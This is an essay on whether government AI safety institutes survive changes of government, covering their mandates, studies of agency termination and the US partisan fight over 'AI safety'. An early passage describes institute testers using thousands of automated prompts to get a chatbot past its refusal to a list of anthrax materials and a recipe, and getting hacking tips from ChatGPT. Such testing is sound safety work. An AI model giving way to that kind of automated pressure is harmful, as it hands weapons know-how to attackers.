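# Political durability of AI safety institutes across changes of government

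## What AI safety institutes are and what it means for one to survive

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have followed. Their names vary. Britain now uses "security" instead of "safety", and the European Union has an AI Office. The American body was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The label "US center" fits all three. Most of these bodies have been through a change of government, leader or priorities, and the effects have varied widely.

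### What an institute does

The institutes' main work is testing AI models, chiefly frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the British institute in which four specialists tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The specialists then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

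These tests do not end in a pass or a fail. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper for the institute, said it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It would evaluate whether a model helps people do harm, how it affects society (through bias or manipulation, for example), how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape human control. The institute would also do foundational research and help pass information between companies, governments and academics. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found much the same pattern of research, standards work and international cooperation in each, with evaluations informing all of it.

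Institutes also publish methods, so that others can run comparable tests. The US center did this on 24 November 2026 with a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. "Uplift" is the usual term for how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it, and "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is now Washington's official word for AI.)

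AI safety institutes also advise ministers. On 29 November 2026, the British institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and used the letter to introduce four principles for AI, including independent checks on developers. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

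All of this depends on access that companies choose to give. The British institute's founding paper acknowledged that its research would need access to frontier systems, which leading companies had pledged to the prime minister earlier in 2023. The New York Times found in 2026 that the institute still had no regulatory power and received no information about how companies train their top models. The US center also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An executive order of June 2026 did not change that. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

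Companies benefit from sharing their models because some tests, such as those on weapons, draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold, and because skilled attackers report flaws to them privately. But a developer that has agreed to share a model can stop, and it has less reason to continue if it thinks nobody in power will read the results. An institute's ability to test models therefore depends partly on its political standing. Because developers can withdraw, institutes also have a motive to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, and Araujo and colleagues noted that critics had already questioned whether such closeness might compromise the institutes' impartiality.

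The EU's AI Office is the exception because it is a regulator that also does an institute's work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), it investigates possible breaches of the EU's rules on general-purpose models and runs evaluations for that purpose.

### Origins and legal footing

AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in funding, and on 26 October Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute was launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed it (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).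 The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan followed in February 2024. By November 2024 these bodies had formed an international network, whose first meeting, in San Francisco, drew technical experts from nine countries and the EU (CSIS, 2024, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*).

Governments founded nearly all of these bodies by executive decision, inside existing departments, because that is quicker than passing a law. Such decisions are also quicker to undo. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature and a minister can reverse a predecessor's decision, while a statute stands until a legislature votes to change it.

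| Body | Host at founding | Legal basis | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision | November 2023 |
| US center | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department's decision, following an executive order | November 2023 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | February 2024 |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission's digital directorate | Commission decision; enforcement duties under a statute, the AI Act | February 2024 |
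| Canadian institute | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Ministerial decision | November 2024 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Ministerial decision; statute in force since January 2026 | November 2024 |
| France | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision, with no new legal entity | January 2025 |
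| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ministerial decision | January 2025 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministerial decision | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 |

A promise of permanence can mean little. In the British institute's founding paper, ministers called the institute a permanent feature of the AI landscape and offered annual funding until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed public money on that scale. No law backed either promise. The paper is still on the government's website, under a notice that it dates from the Sunak government.

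President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, and the US institute within NIST followed days later, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recorded at the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, and the US center carried on without it.

A statute does not guarantee that a particular institute will last, either. South Korea's institute opened before the country's AI Basic Act became law. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" an AI safety institute. That protects the function more than the particular body, since a later minister could designate another one. In the EU, legislators wrote the AI Act, but the Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, placed it inside an existing directorate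 and staffed it largely by reassigning officials.

The choice of host also matters because a host can protect a small unit or absorb it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the American institute sits inside a standards body, whereas Singapore gave the title to an existing research center at a university. Araujo and colleagues collected criticisms of the institutes, including that they duplicate existing bodies such as standards developers, which is the argument a government would use if it wanted a merger.

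### Three kinds of change of government

"Change of government" can mean that a new party takes office, a new leader takes over from the same party, or the same leader adopts new priorities. A new party has the strongest motive to discard an institute its rivals built. A successor from the same party inherits a policy that colleagues helped make, but may have little interest in it. A leader who changes priorities has to explain moving away from a personal commitment, and renaming the institute is a convenient way to do that.

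| Kind of change | Where | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New party | UK | Labour under Keir Starmer replaced Sunak's Conservatives | 5 July 2024 |
| New party | US | Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden | 20 January 2025 |
| New party | South Korea | Lee Jae-myung won the presidency after Yoon Suk Yeol's removal | 4 June 2025 |
| New leader, same party | Japan | Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Fumio Kishida | 1 October 2024 |
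| New leader, same party | Canada | Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau | 14 March 2025 |
| New leader, same party | Japan | Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba | 21 October 2025 |
| New leader, same party | UK | Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer | 20 July 2026 |
| New priorities, same leader | EU | Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission took office | 1 December 2024 |
| New priorities, same leader | UK | Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name | February 2025 |
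| New priorities, same leader | US | The Trump administration renamed the center CAISI | June 2025 |
| New priorities, same leader | US | Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI | 29 September 2026 |

France, India and Australia are missing from the table because they founded their institutes after the US election of November 2024. The important shift for them happened abroad, before they had settled what their institutes were for.

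Some of these entries are debatable. The American renaming of June 2025 counts as new priorities by its date, but it is hard to explain except as a delayed effect of the change of party in January. The British institute kept its name when Labour came in and lost it seven months later, under the same prime minister. Neither body had changed in the week after the handover, so a fair test of durability has to run for at least a year after each change. Burnham took office too recently for that test to be possible yet. He won the Labour leadership only the week before, according to ABC7's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026), and has so far spoken generously of the institute, crediting Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it.

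### Six measures of survival

On 9 November 2026 the US center still existed, in the same agency as in 2023 and with a public list of duties. But according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), it had no head, was issuing no reports and had moved closer to the White House. In a simple count of surviving institutes, it would score the same as the British one, which had two directors and, three weeks later, a letter on the prime minister's desk.

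Existence is therefore only the lowest bar for survival. An institute meets it if the government still runs the institute or a direct successor that took over its people and work. Political scientists who study how agencies end disagree about whether a merger or a loss of functions counts as an ending, so it helps to track five things separately from existence.

The name is the easiest of them to observe and also the easiest to misread. Dropping "safety" in 2025 gave staff and companies some indication of what the government wanted. The latest American change is much less informative. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order of 29 September 2026 applies to official documents and communications across the federal government, so the center's new title reflects no judgment on the center itself.

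An institute's mandate is the set of tasks its government assigns, which can change even if the staff stays the same. NIST now lists unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the US center's duties, along with assessments of rival countries' systems. The center is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which has little to do with testing. The list does not include bias and other harms to society, which had a full heading in the British founding paper.

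Funding is hard to compare. For the British institute, the founding paper promised a yearly sum, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030, and The New York Times gave £360 million without saying over how many years. The American figures are consistent, at about $10 million in both 2024–25 and 2026. Although that is not a cut in cash terms, the center can do less with the money because prices have risen and there are more models to test.

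Staff and leadership are considered together here because a small technical body depends on a few people who could earn far more elsewhere. The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and paid those below the senior level up to £145,000. Some employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and people like that can leave quickly if the work stops mattering. A vacancy at the top is a separate problem because it leaves nobody senior enough to argue for the budget. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US center's director had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

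The last measure, freedom to publish, is the hardest to judge from outside. An institute that publishes nothing may be under orders, short of staff or cautious about helping attackers. What it publishes matters too. The US center's draft guide, released two weeks after the Euronews story, explains how to run tests but doesn't report what a particular model can do. The center did publish one such report in 2026, on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Publishing findings about an American company's model would be a stronger test of its independence. The British institute publishes research, but it shares a good deal of its work only with certain agencies and companies. The useful comparison is between what the same institute released before and after a change of government, sorted into methods, results on foreign models and results on domestic ones.

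## How government agencies end and what protects them

Political scientists have tracked the creation and abolition of government bodies since the 1970s, mostly in the United States and Britain. None of the studies below covers an AI safety institute, but they are good evidence on how often new governments abolish bodies their predecessors created and which features help a body last.

### How often agencies die

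Scholars long assumed that public agencies rarely die. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that agencies become safer with age because they gain clients and allies who defend them. Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by tracing US federal bodies from 1923 to 1973, and found that most survived.

Later reports of Kaufman's death rate seem to conflict. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) says that 15 percent of the 1923 bodies had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives 27 deaths among 421 bodies, or 6 percent. The 421 probably include bodies founded after 1923 that Kaufman found alive in 1973, which his study could not have recorded as dead. Twenty-seven deaths are 15 percent of about 180, so the original group was probably about that size, and 15 percent is the fairer figure.

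Lewis studied a different population and got a very different answer. He took 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which has an appendix of defunct agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, no longer existed. His article gives 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. This high rate is consistent with Glor (2013), which reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government, ahead of private firms.

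The two counts disagree mainly because they sample different agencies. Kaufman's method misses every body that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and so leaves out short-lived ones. It also covers only the executive departments, and many of its bodies performed core functions that any government needs. Kaufman admitted that the selection leaned heavily toward continuity. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, which removes the bias against short-lived ones, but the sample excludes advisory commissions, research institutions and any office too small for the *Manual*, so many AI safety institutes would not have qualified.

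How often agencies die also depends on what counts as a death. Lewis counts an agency as dead if it disappears along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. Renaming an agency or moving it whole to another department does not count. Even by this definition, governments often close agencies, but they seldom give up the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining duties. Counting an agency as alive for as long as its work continued would give far fewer deaths.

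Under Lewis's rule, the US center has survived. It was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, and its duties have changed, but it has always been part of NIST.

### What a change of party does

Lewis studied what raises or lowers an agency's hazard rate, meaning the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The data consisted of 6,550 "agency-years", each covering one agency for one year.

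The rate at which agencies are terminated rises by about 67 percent when the president is from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The rate is also about twice as high when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, because divided government usually leaves an agency's supporters in control of some part of the government. A new House majority makes little difference by itself. The risk is much greater after a complete reversal, from unified control by one party to unified control by the other. Lewis estimates that the rate is 236 percent higher in that case, and that the agencies affected are about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

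Lewis argues that "administrative agencies never escape the politics that created them". Opponents who failed to block an agency try again when they win power. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a technical body that had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and a community survey in Mississippi. When the Eisenhower administration took office, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson abolished the bureau and split its functions between two other services.

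An agency can also be closed by the party that created it. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936 under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. More than half ended within 12 years, before they had operated under a Republican president or Congress, and Democrats closed 83 percent of all those that ended. Some were relief agencies that lost their purpose when the Depression passed.

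Programs behave much like agencies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, programs were cut, altered or eliminated at a higher rate when control of Congress changed party, and program deaths jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the study found young programs had a 4 to 5 percent chance of mutating or dying in each of their first ten years. That adds up to a chance of more than one in three over the decade. The study counts alteration as well as death, so it is a better match for institutes that have kept their staff but lost part of their mandate.

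### Age and budgets

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used largely the same data to test Downs's claim that agencies become safer with age. They argue that a new agency may prove incompetent or disloyal, and that politicians find out only through occasional public failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, a sensible politician waits for more information before acting. The risk of closure should therefore be low at first, rise as failures accumulate, and then fall, because the remaining agencies are mostly the ones that have proved themselves.

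The data fit that pattern of risk rising and then falling, although the timing of the peak is uncertain. The abstract puts it at five years and the conclusion at 12, and one of the models cannot distinguish year two from year five, so it is safest to treat years two through 12 as dangerous. A change of the party in power might produce the same pattern, since an agency's founders rarely lose power in its first year, but the pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis controlled for turnover.

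Their finding on budgets is more surprising. Politicians nearly always justify closing an agency as a way to save money, yet agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. Closure brings severance pay, relocation and disruption, and another agency usually has to take over the work, so a government short of cash has little to gain. The effect weakens in some versions of the model, notably when Carpenter and Lewis account for how many new agencies appeared in the same year. It may also be weaker for small bodies, which cost little to close. British experience agrees about the savings. When the cabinet minister Pat McFadden asked departments to justify every public body, Gill, in *Not another bonfire of the quangos*, pointed out that earlier culls had saved little money. ("Quango" is British slang for a public body that ministers do not run directly.)

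### Building an agency to outlast its founders

If agencies are at risk when their patrons lose power, the patrons have a reason to protect them in advance. This is the theory of insulation, where insulation means any design feature that makes an agency harder for later politicians to abolish or redirect. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians in power expect to lose it one day, so they design new agencies to keep their successors from interfering. In the same year, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described such structures as a way for politicians to credibly promise not to interfere themselves. According to de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), the common thread is that officeholders who fear losing their position want their policies to survive them.

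Lewis pointed out in a 2002 article that clever design offers an agency little protection if a new majority can simply close it. His book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) tested this. As Boin and colleagues report it, agencies were significantly less likely to be terminated if they sat outside existing departments, had heads with fixed terms, and had limits on how many appointees could come from one party. In the 2002 article, agencies created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action, because opponents have to get a repeal through Congress and because such agencies can more easily win support on congressional committees.

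Boin and colleagues then tested these features on the New Deal bodies and found that some of their effects changed as the bodies aged. Having a board or commission at the top made a body more likely to end during its first six or seven years and less likely afterward. Independence from other agencies made a body more likely to end during its first five or six years. In one version of the analysis, closeness to the president made a body less likely to end for roughly its first four years and more likely afterward. A sunset clause, which sets an end date in advance, had no significant effect. Bodies founded by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest, but the difference was not significant once the analysis included other features.

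Evidence from 63 bodies in one unusual decade cannot overturn Lewis's results, but it suggests that a young agency needs a powerful patron more than formal independence, and that an older agency needs independence more. Boin and colleagues concluded that designers should build agencies that can adapt, since nobody can know when a protective feature will become a weakness. They also defended the threat of closure, arguing that an agency has less reason to serve the public if elected politicians cannot close it.

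### Parliamentary systems

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, found that the political distance between the government that founded a British agency and the government of the day had no effect on whether the agency was ended. They followed 723 arm's-length bodies, which work at a distance from ministers, between 1985 and 2008, and recorded 420 endings. They had expected British agencies to be easier to end after an election than American ones, because a prime minister with a majority faces fewer obstacles than a president, who needs Congress to repeal a law.

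Each year, regulators were half as likely to be closed as bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups, and bodies with executive powers were a little over half as likely to be closed as advisory ones. Right-wing governments closed more bodies, whoever had founded them. The effect of debt depended on a body's age and the party in power, so the American finding on deficits does not fully apply. O'Leary (2015) found a similar pattern in the Coalition government's 2010 cuts to public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be listed for abolition or merger, and political turnover was not significant.

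Greasley and Hanretty offer three possible reasons why party doesn't matter. British governments may not build their politics into agencies. The two main parties may avoid closing each other's agencies because each expects the other to retaliate. Or agencies may adapt enough to each new government that closing them would be pointless, in which case their survival doesn't show that they are independent.

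The UK's Food Standards Agency, founded in 2000 after a decade of food scares, shows that an agency can survive a change of government but lose some of its powers. After the 2010 election, the press reported that the new government might abolish it. Ministers kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling, an issue on which it had argued against retailers' interests. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to that change.

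*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, reaches a more political conclusion about a different set of British bodies, the executive agencies that delivered services for departments between 1989 and 2012. To make their mark, ministers ended agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Whether an agency met its targets did not affect its chances of survival, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat safer.

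These results are compatible because Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies and measured distance between governments, while James and colleagues also looked at changes of minister. The British AI institute began as part of a ministry, so the findings on executive agencies are more relevant to its prospects. A new science secretary from the same party may threaten it more than a change of governing party.

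Greasley and Hanretty also define an ending more broadly than Lewis does. They argue that credibility belongs to a particular named organization with a record, so merging or renaming it would "wipe away these embedded beliefs and start again". By this reasoning, renaming the British and American institutes did both some damage, although Lewis would not count either as having ended.

### From Kaufman's count to a yearly risk

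Kaufman's 15 percent over 50 years is easier to compare with other studies as a yearly rate. Let h be the chance that a body ends in any one year, and assume that it never changes. The chance of lasting n years is then

S = (1 − h)^n

Since 85 percent of the bodies lasted 50 years, a constant yearly death rate h would satisfy 0.85 = (1 − h)^50. That makes h about 0.0032, or roughly one death a year for every 300 bodies. At that rate, a body has a 98.7 percent chance of lasting four years, one American presidential term, and a 97.4 percent chance of lasting eight.

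The same formula works for the later studies, with h as the number of endings divided by the number of agency-years.

| Study | Endings | Yearly rate | Lasts four years | Lasts eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, US bodies of 1923 | 15% in 50 years | 0.3% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Lewis, US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 in 6,550 agency-years | 3.8% | 86% | 73% |
| Greasley and Hanretty, UK bodies 1985–2008 | 420 in 5,713 agency-years | 7.4% | 74% | 54% |

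Kaufman's rate would greatly overstate the durability of AI safety institutes, because the organizations he studied had already survived until 1923, whereas the institutes are all in their first few years. Most of the institutes also lack a statute. About half of the agency-years in the American data belong to agencies created by statute. If those agencies run half the risk of the others, Lewis's average of 3.8 percent splits into roughly 2.5 percent for agencies with a statute and 5 percent for those without. At 5 percent a year, the chance of lasting four years is 81 percent and the chance of lasting eight is 66 percent. These estimates are probably still too high for a small unit, since scholars generally expect small agencies to be easier to close, although Lewis's rough measure of size had no clear effect.

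The risk h is not constant. Carpenter and Lewis found that it changes with an agency's age, and a hostile president raises it for several years in a row. An average over calm and turbulent periods therefore understates the danger right after a handover. S also measures only whether an agency still exists, the lowest of the six measures of survival.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its members technical and scientific advice. By 1995 the office was 23 years old, well past the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found agencies most at risk. It was outside the executive branch, so no president could reorganize it. Government was also divided between a Democratic president and a Republican Congress, which normally protects agencies.

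Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed the office the next year. They didn't need to repeal the law that created it, because Congress funds federal agencies through separate annual appropriations, and the new majority ended the office's funding. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, an Interior Department science agency, in the same way that year. According to Boin and colleagues, Congress denied the bureau an appropriation and dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

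The official reason for closing the technology office was to trim spending on Congress itself. According to Carpenter and Lewis, another reason was that many Republicans resented the office's move into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. Democrats had overlooked this expansion while they held the majority, so it did the office no harm until they lost it.

The office was vulnerable because its only customer was also its only source of money. Most AI safety institutes are in much the same position because they depend on a single department. Bills in Congress would give the US center the statute it lacks, but a later Congress could still refuse to fund it.

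### What to expect for AI safety institutes

This research leads to some fairly definite predictions, which the history of the institutes since 2023 can bear out or contradict.

1. A few institutes should close outright. With a dozen bodies and a risk of about 5 percent a year, one should disappear roughly every 20 months.
2. The US center should have been in the most danger from January 2025. It began under a Democratic president, and Trump took office with Republican majorities in both houses. Lewis's estimates for an unfriendly president and for unified government, taken together, imply about three times the risk of a friendly president and a divided government.
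3. In Britain, and perhaps in other parliamentary countries, a new party should matter less than a new minister looking for a project. The British institute's first real test may therefore come after an election, or it may come with a reshuffle.
4. Renaming, merging and narrowing should be much more common than closure, and the first tasks to go should be those that offend the new government or a powerful industry. For AI safety institutes that points to work on bias and social harms. Tests for biological or cyber weapons have fewer enemies.
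5. The EU AI Office and South Korea's institute should be the hardest to end, because a statute requires their functions. The AI Office has the further advantage of being a regulator. Neither is safe from a smaller budget.
6. Good work should not save an institute. If the British results on executive agencies hold, fame makes things worse, and an institute that publishes embarrassing findings about a favored company could be in more danger than a mediocre one that nobody has heard of.
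7. The institutes founded in 2023 are entering their most dangerous years. If the New Deal pattern applies, closeness to a president or prime minister helps them now and will start to count against them around 2028.

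## How "AI safety" became a partisan term in the United States

In 2023, senior Republicans and Democrats in Congress were working on AI rules together. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the May hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license powerful models. In September they published a framework that proposed an independent body to issue the licenses. The same month Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, began a series of closed forums on AI, with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young among the organizers. Both parties used the language of safety. In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to use AI that was safe, secure and resilient.

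President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, whose title included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy", gave Republicans something to oppose. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies. It also told agencies to prevent AI from worsening discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring. Republicans who liked the testing but disliked the civil rights provisions had to accept or reject the order as a whole, and some who had no objection to testing thought using an emergency law was an abuse of power.

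In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of a new term and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In July 2024, the Republicans put repeal in their platform. They accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology and offered instead AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Republican voters had not been demanding repeal. Weeks earlier, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had found that 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*.

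Senator Ted Cruz did the most to turn the platform's complaint into an argument. He was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, and became the committee's chair in 2025. In a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article, Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm argued that America had come to dominate the internet because the Clinton administration left it largely alone, and that Biden was abandoning that approach with AI. In November 2024 Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organizations, in particular Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, were influencing American policy without registering as foreign agents.

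### Three charges under one label

Three complaints about AI safety came from people with different grievances, and by 2025 Republican officials were making all of them at once.

One reason "AI safety" became a partisan term was its association with censorship, or "woke AI". Conservatives argued that when developers and officials said "safety", they meant training models to avoid or slant political subjects. They got an example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini depicted Nazi soldiers as racially diverse and Google stopped it from generating images of people. That December, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, released a staff report that accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech.

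Defenders answered that "bias" in the government's documents mostly meant something narrower, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants of one race. The US institute's record supports them. The evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models that it published with its British counterpart in late 2024 tested biological, cyber and software skills, not political opinions. The complaint had more basis in NIST's wider work, which included guidance on harmful bias and on labelling AI-generated content.

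Cruz made the second accusation most prominently, that safety rules would slow American companies down and help China. Vice President JD Vance took a version of it to the Paris summit in February 2025. The institute could not regulate anyone, and Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, argued that safety produces trust, which leads to adoption and then innovation. But voluntary guidance can become binding later, and critics could point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to consider the institute's guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

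The third charge was capture, meaning that the people who wanted safety rules would profit from them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that large AI companies were using people sincerely worried about AI as cover for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That October, Politico reported that a group backed by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of a network of congressional and agency staff. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long financed AI risk research. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law that exempted developers with annual revenue under $500 million.

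Some Democrats were also concerned about outside influence. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to question how the new institute planned to choose which organizations would receive research money.

Start-up investors could complain both that safety rules would cripple American companies and that the biggest American companies wanted them, because they expected incumbents to absorb the cost and small firms to go under. The censorship charge had little to do with either complaint, but it was much easier to explain at a rally. Together, the three complaints gave nearly every part of the Republican coalition a reason to distrust the term "AI safety", including people who had no objection to testing whether a chatbot would help somebody make anthrax.

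### From the platform to the partner agreement

In March 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, Wired's Will Knight reported that NIST had sent a rewritten research agreement to members of the US institute's consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

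The earlier agreement had encouraged work on the problem of models discriminating by gender, race, age or wealth, and had asked for tools to trace where content comes from and to label synthetic material. The new agreement dropped both requests and gave one working group the task of developing tests that would strengthen America's position in global AI.

The new wording can be traced to the Republican platform of July 2024, which used the phrase "human flourishing". Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 repeated it, along with "economic competitiveness", and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias". The phrases then appeared in a technical agreement about measurement, so it is hard to believe that NIST's scientists came up with them independently. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told Wired that she was not surprised the plan had to be rewritten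 for the institute to continue. If she was right, the institute dropped some of its vocabulary to survive, which is the kind of adaptation that Greasley and Hanretty suspected among British agencies.

The change also ended less of the work on bias than it seemed to. Partners could still study whether models were biased, but the government now cared about a different kind of bias.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens accuracy. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, objected that the administration was itself using government power to shape what chatbots say. The order gave the US center no task, but the White House's AI Action Plan, released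 the same day, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many American companies use.

In these documents, the administration objected to particular subjects but did not tell the center to stop testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### What voters wanted

"AI safety" does not appear to have become a partisan cause among the public. Pollsters have not found that Republican voters oppose it or are indifferent to it.

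The newest survey with results by party is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October got the same result among Republicans, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The AP-NORC survey, summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), probably has the best sampling because it used a randomly recruited panel. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll, asked likely voters to choose between safety and innovation. Republican and Democratic pollsters jointly conducted the survey in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*.

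| Poll | Date and sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026, national | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, via 商傳媒 | Six days to 5 October 2026, registered voters | Support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
| AP-NORC, via Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
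| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, voters | Give priority to protecting the public interest | 83% | 77% |
| Navigator Research | December 2025, national | Want more regulation of AI | 63% | 59% |

In every row, most Republicans take the cautious side. Wording explains some of the variation, since "safety" and "the public interest" are hard to oppose, while many conservatives generally dislike "more regulation." The Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos figures are more telling because 61 percent of Republicans still chose more regulation.

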